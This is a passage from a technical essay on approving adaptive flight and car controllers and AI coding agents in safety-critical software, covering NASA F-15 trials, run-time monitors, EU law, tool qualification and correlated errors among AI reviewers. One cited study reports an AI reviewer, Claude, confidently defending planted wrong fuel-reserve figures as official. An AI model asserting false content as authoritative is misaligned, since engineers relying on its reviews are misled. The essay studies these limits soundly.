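They concluded that the existing regulatory framework needed no major change if developers relied more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. This was hopeful, because it depended on methods that did not exist. Nobody knew how to divide the learned values into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, or how to measure whether verification had covered them. By then, adaptive controllers had flown in research aircraft and guided bombs, but not in commercial aircraft.

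The study also lists what the requirements for an adaptive controller should specify in advance: when adaptation may start, the range allowed for each learned value, and how the system will detect a breach and recover. The controller should not learn from noise, and it should not jolt the aircraft when adaptation starts or stops.

A controller that has been proven stable may still adapt so quickly that it lurches on the way to its new settings, or so slowly that it doesn't recover soon enough. Wilkinson and colleagues point to L1 adaptive control, a design method that separates the speed of adaptation from the guarantee of stability. A regulator could then examine a proof, although the proof would hold only while the aircraft met its assumptions.

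### NASA's trials on an F-15

In 2006, NASA let a neural network adjust the controls of a heavily modified F-15 in flight while software simulated damage to the aircraft. The network's rule resembled the one above. It calculated each correction by multiplying an error by an input and adding a damping term. It did this every 0.0125 seconds, so each weight could change up to 288,000 times an hour. The weights adjusted the controller's gains.

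In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe trials in which one stabilator was frozen. The stabilators are the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. During these trials, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold position. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

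| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But on two flights Pilot B, unlike Pilot A, experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A rated the same failure much more favourably after some practice, and both pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to compensate.

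The engineers traced the oscillation mainly to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. Another weight could have cancelled the effect, but it barely changed because the roll errors stayed below the network's threshold for learning, even during the oscillation. The designers had set this threshold to stop the network from learning from trivial errors.

In a second set of trials, the software made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that adaptation helped a great deal. At the most severe setting flown both with and without the network, the network raised the drop in control-loop strength needed to make the aircraft unstable from 18% to 44%. It also raised the loop's tolerance of extra lag from 17 to 46 degrees of a cycle.

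However, these figures describe the aircraft with the weights fixed at their average during a test manoeuvre. In flight, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The network continued to strengthen the control loop, which matched the desired response more closely but reduced the safety margin at high frequencies. The rule for adjusting the weights responded to errors and did not measure this margin. Approval based on the stability of the average settings would not have covered the settings the controller moved to next. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes the improved designs with which NASA continued the work.

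### How a run-time monitor works

NASA could fly an unproven network because other software stood between it and the control surfaces. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately verified component that overrides a controller when it leaves set limits. In the elevator computer, the arrangement would work like this:

1. The adaptive controller calculates an elevator command. It is "untrusted", meaning that nobody has verified it to the level its task requires.
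2. The monitor reads the aircraft's sensors and checks a switching condition, a rule that defines when the aircraft is too close to danger.
3. If the aircraft is safely inside the limits, the command goes to the actuator.
4. If it is not, the monitor disconnects the adaptive controller and connects a backup, an ordinary fixed controller that engineers have verified in full.
5. The backup keeps control until the aircraft is well inside the limits again, or for the rest of the flight.

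This approach appeals to approvers because they can focus the most demanding evidence requirements on the monitor, the switch and the backup. These parts are small and do not change, so people can sign off on them under existing rules.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* describes a version of this arrangement on the F-15. The network ran on a single processor, and its software had a lower safety class than the control laws, which ran on four redundant channels. A "floating limiter" kept the network's command within a window that could drift only at a set rate. If the command moved faster, the limiter held it at the edge of the window and started a counter. The system dropped to a fallback mode if the command stayed at the edge too long or crossed a fixed outer limit. The only safety disengagements in the trials followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

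### A switch that comes too late

Suppose an aircraft's wing stalls if it meets the air at more than 15 degrees. The designers set the monitor to switch at 12 degrees, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. A bad adaptation then drives the nose up, and the angle is increasing by 10 degrees per second when it passes 12 degrees.

The monitor waits for several readings to agree and the actuator takes time to reverse, so 0.2 seconds pass before the backup has an effect. By then the angle is 14 degrees. The backup can reduce the rate by 20 degrees per second every second, so it needs half a second to stop the motion, during which the angle grows by another 2.5 degrees. The angle peaks at 16.5 degrees and the wing stalls, although the monitor and the backup both worked as specified.

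A better switching condition accounts for speed as well as position. The monitor should switch when

angle + rate × delay + rate² ÷ (2 × braking)

reaches 15 degrees, where braking is how quickly the backup can reduce the rate. At 10 degrees per second, the monitor switches at 10.5 degrees. At 1 degree per second, it can wait until 14.8, so it does not take control away needlessly during gentle flying.

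Even this formula assumes that the rate stays constant during the delay. If the faulty controller is still increasing the rate by 20 degrees per second every second, a switch at 12 degrees leads to a peak of 19.3 degrees. The designers must therefore assume the worst command the adaptive controller could send before the switch takes effect.

The delay also includes the lag from any filter on the monitor's sensors. With the faster filter from the earlier examples, the monitor would react 12 milliseconds sooner, but the extra noise could make it switch unnecessarily.

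### What the monitor has to guarantee

Above all, engineers must prove that whenever the monitor leaves the adaptive controller in charge, the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over after the longest possible delay. The proof must cover every command the adaptive controller might send in the meantime, so engineers do not need to know how the controller learns.

The proof also requires that the monitor's sensors be trustworthy and that the adaptive software be unable to alter the monitor or take the processor time it needs. For example, a monitor that read only the same faulty sensor as Boeing's MCAS would also have found the nose too high and let MCAS keep pushing it down.

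The handover is itself a hazard. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a monitor that resets an adapted value to the middle of its range, and warn that the jump could be unsafe. If the elevator gain had adapted to 2 in a range from 0.5 to 2.5, a reset to 1.5 would immediately cut the damaged aircraft's response by a quarter. Designers can switch gradually from one controller to the other, but this adds to the delay.

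More seriously, there may be no suitable backup. Adaptive control is most valuable when damage has changed the aircraft so much that a fixed controller can no longer keep it stable. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a backup may be infeasible in such cases, and that approval might then rest entirely on analysis done beforehand. A monitor is therefore better suited to adaptation that improves the performance of an undamaged aircraft than to adaptation that rescues a damaged one. A manufacturer could argue that a rescue system only has to be better than a near-certain crash, but it would have to show that the system never engages on an undamaged aircraft.

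### Hazards that nobody listed

A monitor checks only the conditions its designers specified, so it can miss a hazard they did not foresee. This seems to have happened with the F-15's roll oscillation. The limiter checked the size and speed of the network's commands, but it was a pilot who noticed the oscillation, which is not among the reported disengagements.

Defenders of monitors can reply that designers need to list only the dangerous outcomes, which are far fewer than their causes. An aircraft can stall, overstress its structure or hit the ground for thousands of reasons, and a monitor can guard against those outcomes without identifying the cause. The list of outcomes can be incomplete, as can the hazard analysis for a fixed controller.

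This is a good reply where sensors can measure the danger directly, as they can for speed or structural load. It is weaker where the danger comes from how a person and a machine react to each other, or where the system cannot check whether its estimates are correct. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this lack of ground truth during operation as a limit on run-time monitoring. For example, an infusion pump can directly measure the pressure in its line, but not whether the patient is receiving the right dose for their condition.

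### A safety net that lists every error

Designers can list all of a network's errors if they already know the right answer for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. One advises pilots to turn left or right, and the other to climb or descend. Each system starts from a large table that gives the best advice for every combination of positions, speeds and other inputs on a grid.

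The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables, then tested them on every grid point and stored the correct advice for each wrong answer in a smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network's advice only if the situation isn't listed there.

| | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
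| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined software gives the right advice at every grid point, which is a stronger result than a high test score because no case on the grid is left untested. It would be just as correct with a badly trained network, because the safety net would be larger. The software answers in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

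But real aircraft fly between the grid points, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest point, and the guarantee does not show that the rounded advice is right. The researchers measure the memory saving against a table of at least 4 GiB for a much fuller version of the problem. On the simplified grids, a plain table with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, which is less than the networks and safety nets together. The study is therefore better evidence that engineers can find and correct all of a network's errors than that the method saves memory.

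The method also requires a frozen network, because changing even one weight could make the list of errors out of date. Checking 36.5 million points one at a time, at the speed the researchers measured, would take nearly half an hour. That would be acceptable after retraining but is far too slow for a controller that changes 80 times a second. An adaptive controller also has no table of right answers for damage that nobody predicted, so instead of a list of its mistakes, it needs a monitor that tracks the aircraft's behavior.

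### Self-evolving machinery in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) explicitly covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration contractors. The manufacturer cannot certify these systems alone. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must assess them.

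The regulation also bases approval on limits. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not generate settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must allow people to correct the machine at all times.

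The wording is unclear in two cases. A model that learned in the factory and then stopped has arguably finished evolving, but a manufacturer would take less risk by calling it "partially self-evolving". The elevator's one-line rule certainly evolves, but it may be too simple to count as machine learning. If so, a manufacturer could avoid the third-party assessment even though its adaptive law could still go unstable.

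The regulation matters most for machines such as industrial robots. It does not cover aircraft or type-approved cars, but lawmakers in other fields can use it as a model of what approval of a learning controller could cover.

### Changes determined in advance under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

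The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plans can similarly cover automatic updates.

Suppose an infusion pump's neural network adjusts itself to each patient. If the documentation gives the learning rule, the permitted range and the resulting range of alarm performance, the provider can argue that it determined all the later changes in advance. If the network moves outside the documented ranges, the exception no longer applies. The Act does not specify how precise the description must be, but writing only "the network will improve with use" would determine very little about the changes in advance.

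### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, changed where and when these rules apply. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Under the Omnibus, only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and these exclude the rules on conformity assessment and substantial modification. The stated reason for the move was that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act might overlap, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission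 may still add AI-specific health and safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

Medical devices remain in Section A, and Freshfields describes them as fully in scope. However, the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commission can now narrow the AI Act's application where a sector's own law already has similar rules. The pump's maker should therefore plan for the substantial-modification rule from August 2028, while watching for a Commission decision that limits it.

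Civil aviation and type-approved cars were already in Section B. The AI Act affects them mainly by requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. A learning controller for an aircraft's elevator therefore still needs approval from EASA, which does not yet permit one, and a learning brake controller needs vehicle type approval.

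## Whether an AI that writes code is a developer or a tool

Engineers can check an AI-written filter before any aircraft or car runs it, unlike the new values a controller sets as it adapts in service. How much they must check depends on whether the company treats the AI as a programmer, whose work someone always checks, or as a tool whose output it can trust.

### Two ways to classify a coding agent

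A company that treats the AI as a developer assumes that the AI's code may be wrong. Engineers trace the new filter to its requirements, review it and test it, just as they would if a colleague had written it. Nobody has to prove that the AI is reliable, but the company saves time only on writing the code. It must also find an independent checker other than the AI.

A company that treats the AI as a trusted tool can skip or shorten some of those checks only if it qualifies the tool, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough to justify doing so.

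The AI is formally a tool in both cases, because neither DO-178C nor ISO 26262 has a category for a non-human developer. Calling it a developer is shorthand for using an unqualified tool and checking everything it produces. Companies have long used compilers this way, testing the compiled program rather than trying to prove that the compiler has no faults. Some code generators are qualified instead. Ansys's SCADE Suite KCG, for example, turns a formal model into C code by fixed rules, and its qualification lets aircraft makers skip much of the usual review of that code.

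An engineer who prompts an AI to write code cannot sign the independent review of that code, even if the AI is called "the developer." The engineer worded the request and chose which attempt to accept, so they would probably miss any misunderstanding in the request when reviewing the code.

### Tool qualification in aviation

DO-178C requires a company to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes, unless the company verifies the tool's output in the usual way. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that the standard separates development tools, which can introduce errors into the airborne software, from verification tools. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to qualify both.

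Three criteria determine how demanding the qualification is. They combine with the software level to give a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: automates a check, and the company uses the result to cut other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
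| Criterion 3: automates a check, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's maker must develop it about as rigorously as level A flight software, with requirements, design documents, reviews and tests that exercise the tool's own code. At TQL-5, the user doesn't need to examine the tool's internals, but must write down what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it.

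These levels differ because a code generator is judged riskier than a checker. A faulty generator can put a new error into an elevator computer, while a faulty checker can only miss an existing one.

### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262 starts from similar questions but grades the answers differently. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* stresses that the standard does not demand qualification for every tool. Engineers first decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or hide one that already exists. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* sets out the grades:

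- Tool impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that no such possibility exists, and TI2 otherwise.
- Tool error detection is TD1 if they have high confidence that somebody or something will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

The two grades give a tool confidence level:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
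| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification; TCL1 tools are exempt. The standard offers four methods: pointing to successful past use, evaluating the tool's development process, validating the tool by testing it, and developing it to a safety standard. Siemens, which sells engineering software, warns that some methods don't suit the higher ASILs.

TCL1 means that the surrounding process should catch the tool's errors. The name "confidence level" can be misleading, because a TCL1 rating is not evidence that the tool itself is reliable. Oscar Slotosch, founder of the tool-qualification company Validas, told Automotive Testing Technology International that a TCL1 tool "must be used carefully as it is not trustworthy".

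Medical device makers follow a more general rule. ISO 13485 requires them to validate software they use in their quality systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk.

### The same agent in five roles

Suppose one coding agent works on both the pitch-rate filter at level A and the wheel-speed filter at ASIL D. Its classification depends on what the engineers still do themselves:

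| How the company uses the agent | Aircraft, level A | Car, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| It writes the filter, and engineers carry out every normal review and test | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
| It writes the filter, and engineers run all the tests but review only a sample of edits | Criterion 1: TQL-1 | TI2, arguably TD2: TCL2 |
| It writes the filter and the tests, and the company installs whatever passes | Criterion 1: TQL-1 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
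| It reviews the filter in place of the second engineer | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2; TCL depends on later checks |
| It reviews the filter, and the company drops some tests because it found nothing | Criterion 2: TQL-4 | TI2, probably TD3: TCL3 |

Under the aviation rule, a company must qualify the agent at the most demanding level as soon as its engineers stop fully verifying the agent's code. The car standard lets a company argue for a middle grade, so it can reduce reviews more gradually, but assessors also have more to disagree about.

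In aviation, an AI reviewer could replace a human reviewer of level A code after qualifying at only the lowest tool qualification level. The company would still have to state what the reviewer must detect and show that it detects it. For a language model, a claim such as "finds every departure from the low-level requirements" would be very hard to demonstrate.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) proposes a finer classification of engineering uses of language models, based on how much the model does alone, how much harm its output could cause, and how easily people can observe what the output contains. The last property separates a one-line change to α, which a reviewer can understand at a glance, from a 3,000-line rewrite that would have the same TI and could, in theory, have the same TD. The paper warns against both unwarranted rejection of these tools and over-reliance on them.

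### Why a language model is hard to qualify

To qualify a code generator, a company needs a description of the correct output for each permitted input. This is possible for SCADE because its input is a formal model with a defined meaning. A coding agent takes instructions in English, such as "make the pitch-rate filter faster without too much noise", and no document defines the correct code for that instruction.

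Varying output adds to the difficulty. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation standard, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A coding agent may write the filter differently each time it runs. Every version could be correct, so variation alone doesn't make the agent unsafe, but testing one version provides only weak evidence about the next.

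The evidence used to qualify a tool also goes out of date when the tool changes. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, lists what a company must specify when it plans to use a tool under ISO 26262, including the tool's identity, configuration, use case and execution environment. Sightsys, a vendor of compiler-testing products, points out that even a new compiler version or a changed setting alters the tool's qualification state. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a customer who uses a model over the internet may not know which version answered. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, could record which models the experiment requested but could not confirm which ones answered.

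A company relying on statistics alone would have to check about 30,000 representative edits in full, and find no dangerous errors, to be 95% confident that fewer than one edit in 10,000 contains one. At 200 edits a week, this would take nearly three years, and the model's maker would have withdrawn it long before then.

Meeting TQL-1 would be even harder, because the AI company would have to open its development process to the standard's reviews, and nobody could trace the model's billions of weights to tool requirements.

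All this gives companies reason to leave the agent unqualified and qualify the programs that check its work. Test runners, proof checkers and static analysers (which search code for known kinds of fault without running it) stay the same when the company switches to a new model. EASA has suggested that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, which leads to the same arrangement.

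### Early experiments with car code

Two German and Swedish projects from 2025 tried to automate much of this checking. Both used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are out of date, but their designs are still instructive.

Kirchner and Knoll, of the Technical University of Munich, built a pipeline for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. In *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) they describe how it works:

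1. Engineers write structured specifications of the function's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
2. The model, a small one called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that runs on the company's own computer, writes a C++ function.
3. Programs check the function's structure, compile it, analyse it against coding rules such as MISRA, and run unit tests.
4. If a check fails, the model tries again. The researchers recommend withholding the details of failed unit tests so that the model cannot tailor its code to them.
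5. Code that passes drives a simulated car behind another vehicle that moves at random.

In three runs, the model took an average of 16.3 iterations to pass the checks in step 3. Unit tests accounted for 8 of these and the coding-rule analysis for 4.3. All three functions kept the simulated car about 10 metres behind the other vehicle, mostly between 8 and 12, and stayed within the acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared.

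Three successes in simulation are very little evidence for a brake controller. The requirements may also conflict, because the researchers chose a nominal following distance of 10 metres and a minimum gap that grows with speed. If the minimum were one second of travel, it would exceed 10 metres above 36 km/h. A pipeline can show only that code meets the requirements it is given, so a person would have to notice the conflict.

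Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars, compared six models in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. They asked each model to write Python code for cruise control and for an evasive manoeuvre, in which the car changes lane because braking cannot prevent a collision. Each model made 20 separate attempts at each function. If the code ran but failed a simulated scenario, a program turned the simulation's logs into a written report, and the model had one chance to correct the code.

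The evasive manoeuvre had seven scenarios. In three, another car cut in and braked when it was only 0.4 seconds ahead. Two more blocked the escape lane, and the last two tested whether the car changed lane for no reason. The table gives the number of programs that passed every scenario:

| Model | Cruise control | Evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 | 0 |
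| CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 did better on cruise control, perhaps because public examples of it are plentiful. Five of its 11 cruise-control successes came from corrections it made after feedback. But of its 20 attempts to correct its evasive-manoeuvre code, three produced programs that would not run and three more crashed in some scenarios. The pipeline discarded these failures because it kept the better version each time.

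The researchers then showed a recorded demonstration to 11 experts at two carmakers, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Seven called the tool "very useful" and the other four "useful". Several rejected the common complaint that AI-written code is hard to understand, and one found it easier to read than human code. The group still insisted that people must review and test code for production, and one expert warned that a model might miss a function's purpose because it lacks the context of the whole system. The experts were enthusiastic about the tool as a prototyping aid in the concept phase, the use Nouri and colleagues intended.

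### What newer agents can do

The nearest comparison from 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, uses missile-defence code instead of car code. It used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment, with 23 models and three programming languages. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program independently. The program checked radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

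Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 admission tests. The researchers then ran each of these programs on a million random inputs, and 27 made no mistakes. GPT-4 had two successes in 20 starts, and the gap is too large to dismiss, although the tasks differ. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may also have seen discussions or solutions of it in training.

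Even results this good do not justify trusting the agent and cutting the checks, because the worst of the 48 programs also passed all 200 admission tests and then failed on 10,469 of the million inputs.

### Proposals for AI reviewers

If people cannot read everything an agent writes, another AI system could read it for them. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA presented a cautious version of this idea in June 2026. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI tool that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. The tool checks whether engineers have broken each requirement down properly and whether the result is correct, complete and consistent.

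The tool may flag a requirement but not edit it, and a person decides what to do. NVIDIA's engineers want AI reviewers like this in place before they introduce AI systems that generate requirements or code. The reviewers would then check the generators, and people would oversee both, an arrangement the engineers call "Human-over-AI-over-AI".

They rate the tool TI2, because it could mask an error, and TD1, because they expect other safeguards to catch its mistakes. These ratings give TCL1, the result they expect from a formal assessment. They add that nobody may use the tool as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate.

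The TD1 rating depends partly on later engineering work and on the people who use the tool. According to the same presentation, manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If engineers respond by reading only the requirements that the tool flags, nobody will review the ones it wrongly passes, and the TD1 rating will no longer be sound.

NVIDIA's engineers would accept false alarms to miss fewer defects. That is sensible for safety, but checking the alarms takes time. Suppose an automated reviewer compared 10 million pairs of documents and wrongly flagged 1% of them. At ten minutes each, engineers would need about 2,000 working days to read the 100,000 false alarms. This is still far less work than a full manual review, but it is only useful if the engineers keep taking the alarms seriously. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend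 to reject code that meets its requirements, so engineers would need to measure the false-alarm rate before relying on such an estimate.

Evidence from code review supports the ban on editing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution, and the other inspected it without running it and submitted a final version.

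| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13 that had been correct. A reviewer that could only flag problems would not have broken those 13, though its false alarms would have wasted some attention.

In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Slotosch (2025) outlines an ISO 26262 toolchain in which AI systems design the software architecture, write code and tests, and carry out reviews. Only a few human interventions would remain. He classifies each AI tool and adds conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. He describes the concept as "primarily theoretical" and reports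 no practical experience with it.

The choice of checks is sensible, but coverage measures only whether tests run each line of code, not whether they expect the right answer. If one AI system writes the filter and its tests from the same misreading of the requirement, every line can run and every test can pass even though the filter is wrong.

### Does a second AI supply independence?

The AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it can easily misread a requirement in the same way. The pitch-rate requirement, for example, limits the filter's delay to 10 milliseconds. With α = 1/9, the filter lags slow movements by 8 milliseconds, which meets the limit if "delay" means that lag. But the filter takes 20 milliseconds to register 90% of a sudden jump, so it fails if "delay" means that time instead. If the aircraft's designers meant the second definition and both AI systems use the first,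 the reviewer will approve a filter that fails the requirement.

The cost of such coincidences is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The fraction that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, together they would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 3.25% if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. In the correlated case, the second reviewer would still catch about two-thirds of the errors the first one missed, but an engineer who multiplied 10% by 10% would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of more than three.

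A correlation of 0.25 between errors is realistic for language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports this figure for pairs drawn from 15 models that judged the same factual claims. The two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading the models' internal activations instead of their answers reduced this to 9.1%, but only because that method was more accurate. Its errors were at least as correlated. The correlation may be higher when one model judges another's work, according to the study.

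Better models may not solve the problem, because although they make fewer mistakes, those mistakes are more likely to be shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

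Programs written by different agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent these shared failures.

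Human programmers also made coinciding errors in 1986, so the problem is not unique to AI. Aviation and car standards define independence by who did the work and whom they report to, not by whether two people's mistakes coincide. A defender of AI review could fairly say that critics hold it to a test human reviewers have never had to pass. But two copies of one model are almost identical, without even the differences in training and experience that two engineers have. A company can also use the same model on every project, so one blind spot could affect every controller the company makes.

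Independence also protects reviewers from pressure, which members of Boeing's certification unit faced when their independence failed. An AI reviewer has no job to lose, but a project manager who controls its instructions could tell it to ignore noise warnings, or replace it with a more lenient model. An AI reviewer would meet ISO 26262's grade I3 for independence only if somebody outside the project controlled its version, instructions and thresholds.

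### What different models and fixed checks add

Using different models helps to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and let groups of programs vote on each answer. They compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent errors would have given:

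| Group | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs | 44% | 27% |
| Five programs | 44% | 24% |

Mixing models therefore recovered less than half of the ideal benefit, and adding two more programs made no difference. Asking a model to be unconventional hardly changed which tests it failed. Errors coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and safety engineers worry about these cases most.

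Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about voting. When they combined their 48 programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of this success came from the 27 programs that had no faults, because about 60% of the groups contain at least two of them and so cannot lose a vote. More than half of the individual failures came from the worst program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting therefore protects well against one bad program, but it could not remove the shared geometric mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

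Song tested reviewing, as opposed to voting, by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. The reviewer's ability, rather than the diversity of models, may explain the difference, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. Song also discarded one set of records because he could not confirm that a model had produced them.

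A check helps more when it brings in information that the code does not contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested whether four AI reviewers could find planted errors that contradict published rules in specialised fields, without being shown the rules. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Three of the four reviewers missed this in all five attempts, and one of them, Claude, confidently defended the swapped figures as the official rule. All four missed an error in the order of medical diagnosis codes. Claude had found every error in an earlier trial that used textbook programming errors.

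Zietsman also wrote executable scenarios, which state an input and the required result in a form a computer can run. These caught every error, which was partly inevitable because he wrote them knowing where the errors were. The trials were also small, and two of the four reviewers used models from the same company. But the scenarios worked because they contained the correct fuel reserves and the code did not, and that does not depend on the size of the trials.

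An engineer who knows what the aircraft's designers meant by "delay" could write a test for the pitch-rate filter that feeds in a sudden jump and requires the output to reach 90% of it within 10 milliseconds. The test would reject α = 1/9 no matter which model wrote the filter or how many others approved it. A formal proof would also rule it out if its definition of delay were correct. The company could then replace its coding agent every few months and keep the test, as long as no agent had permission to change it.

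## What regression evidence can and cannot establish

An engineer who knows what "delay" means can write a test that shows whether the new pitch-rate filter is fast enough. That test does not show whether the faster filter has disrupted something else in the elevator computer, so engineers also need regression evidence, which is evidence that a change has not damaged what worked before. To gather it, they work out what the change could affect, choose which tests to repeat, measure how much of the code those tests exercise, and run the software on the real computer. We assume here that the aircraft's designers used "delay" to mean the lag for slow movements, so that α = 1/9 meets their 10-millisecond limit and the only doubt is about side effects.

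### What reads the signal

In change impact analysis, engineers start from the edited line of code and trace where its data goes. In the elevator computer, the filtered pitch rate might go to the control law that moves the elevator, an alarm for violent pitching, a run-time monitor and a maintenance recorder. Engineers examine each of these, and then whatever uses their outputs.

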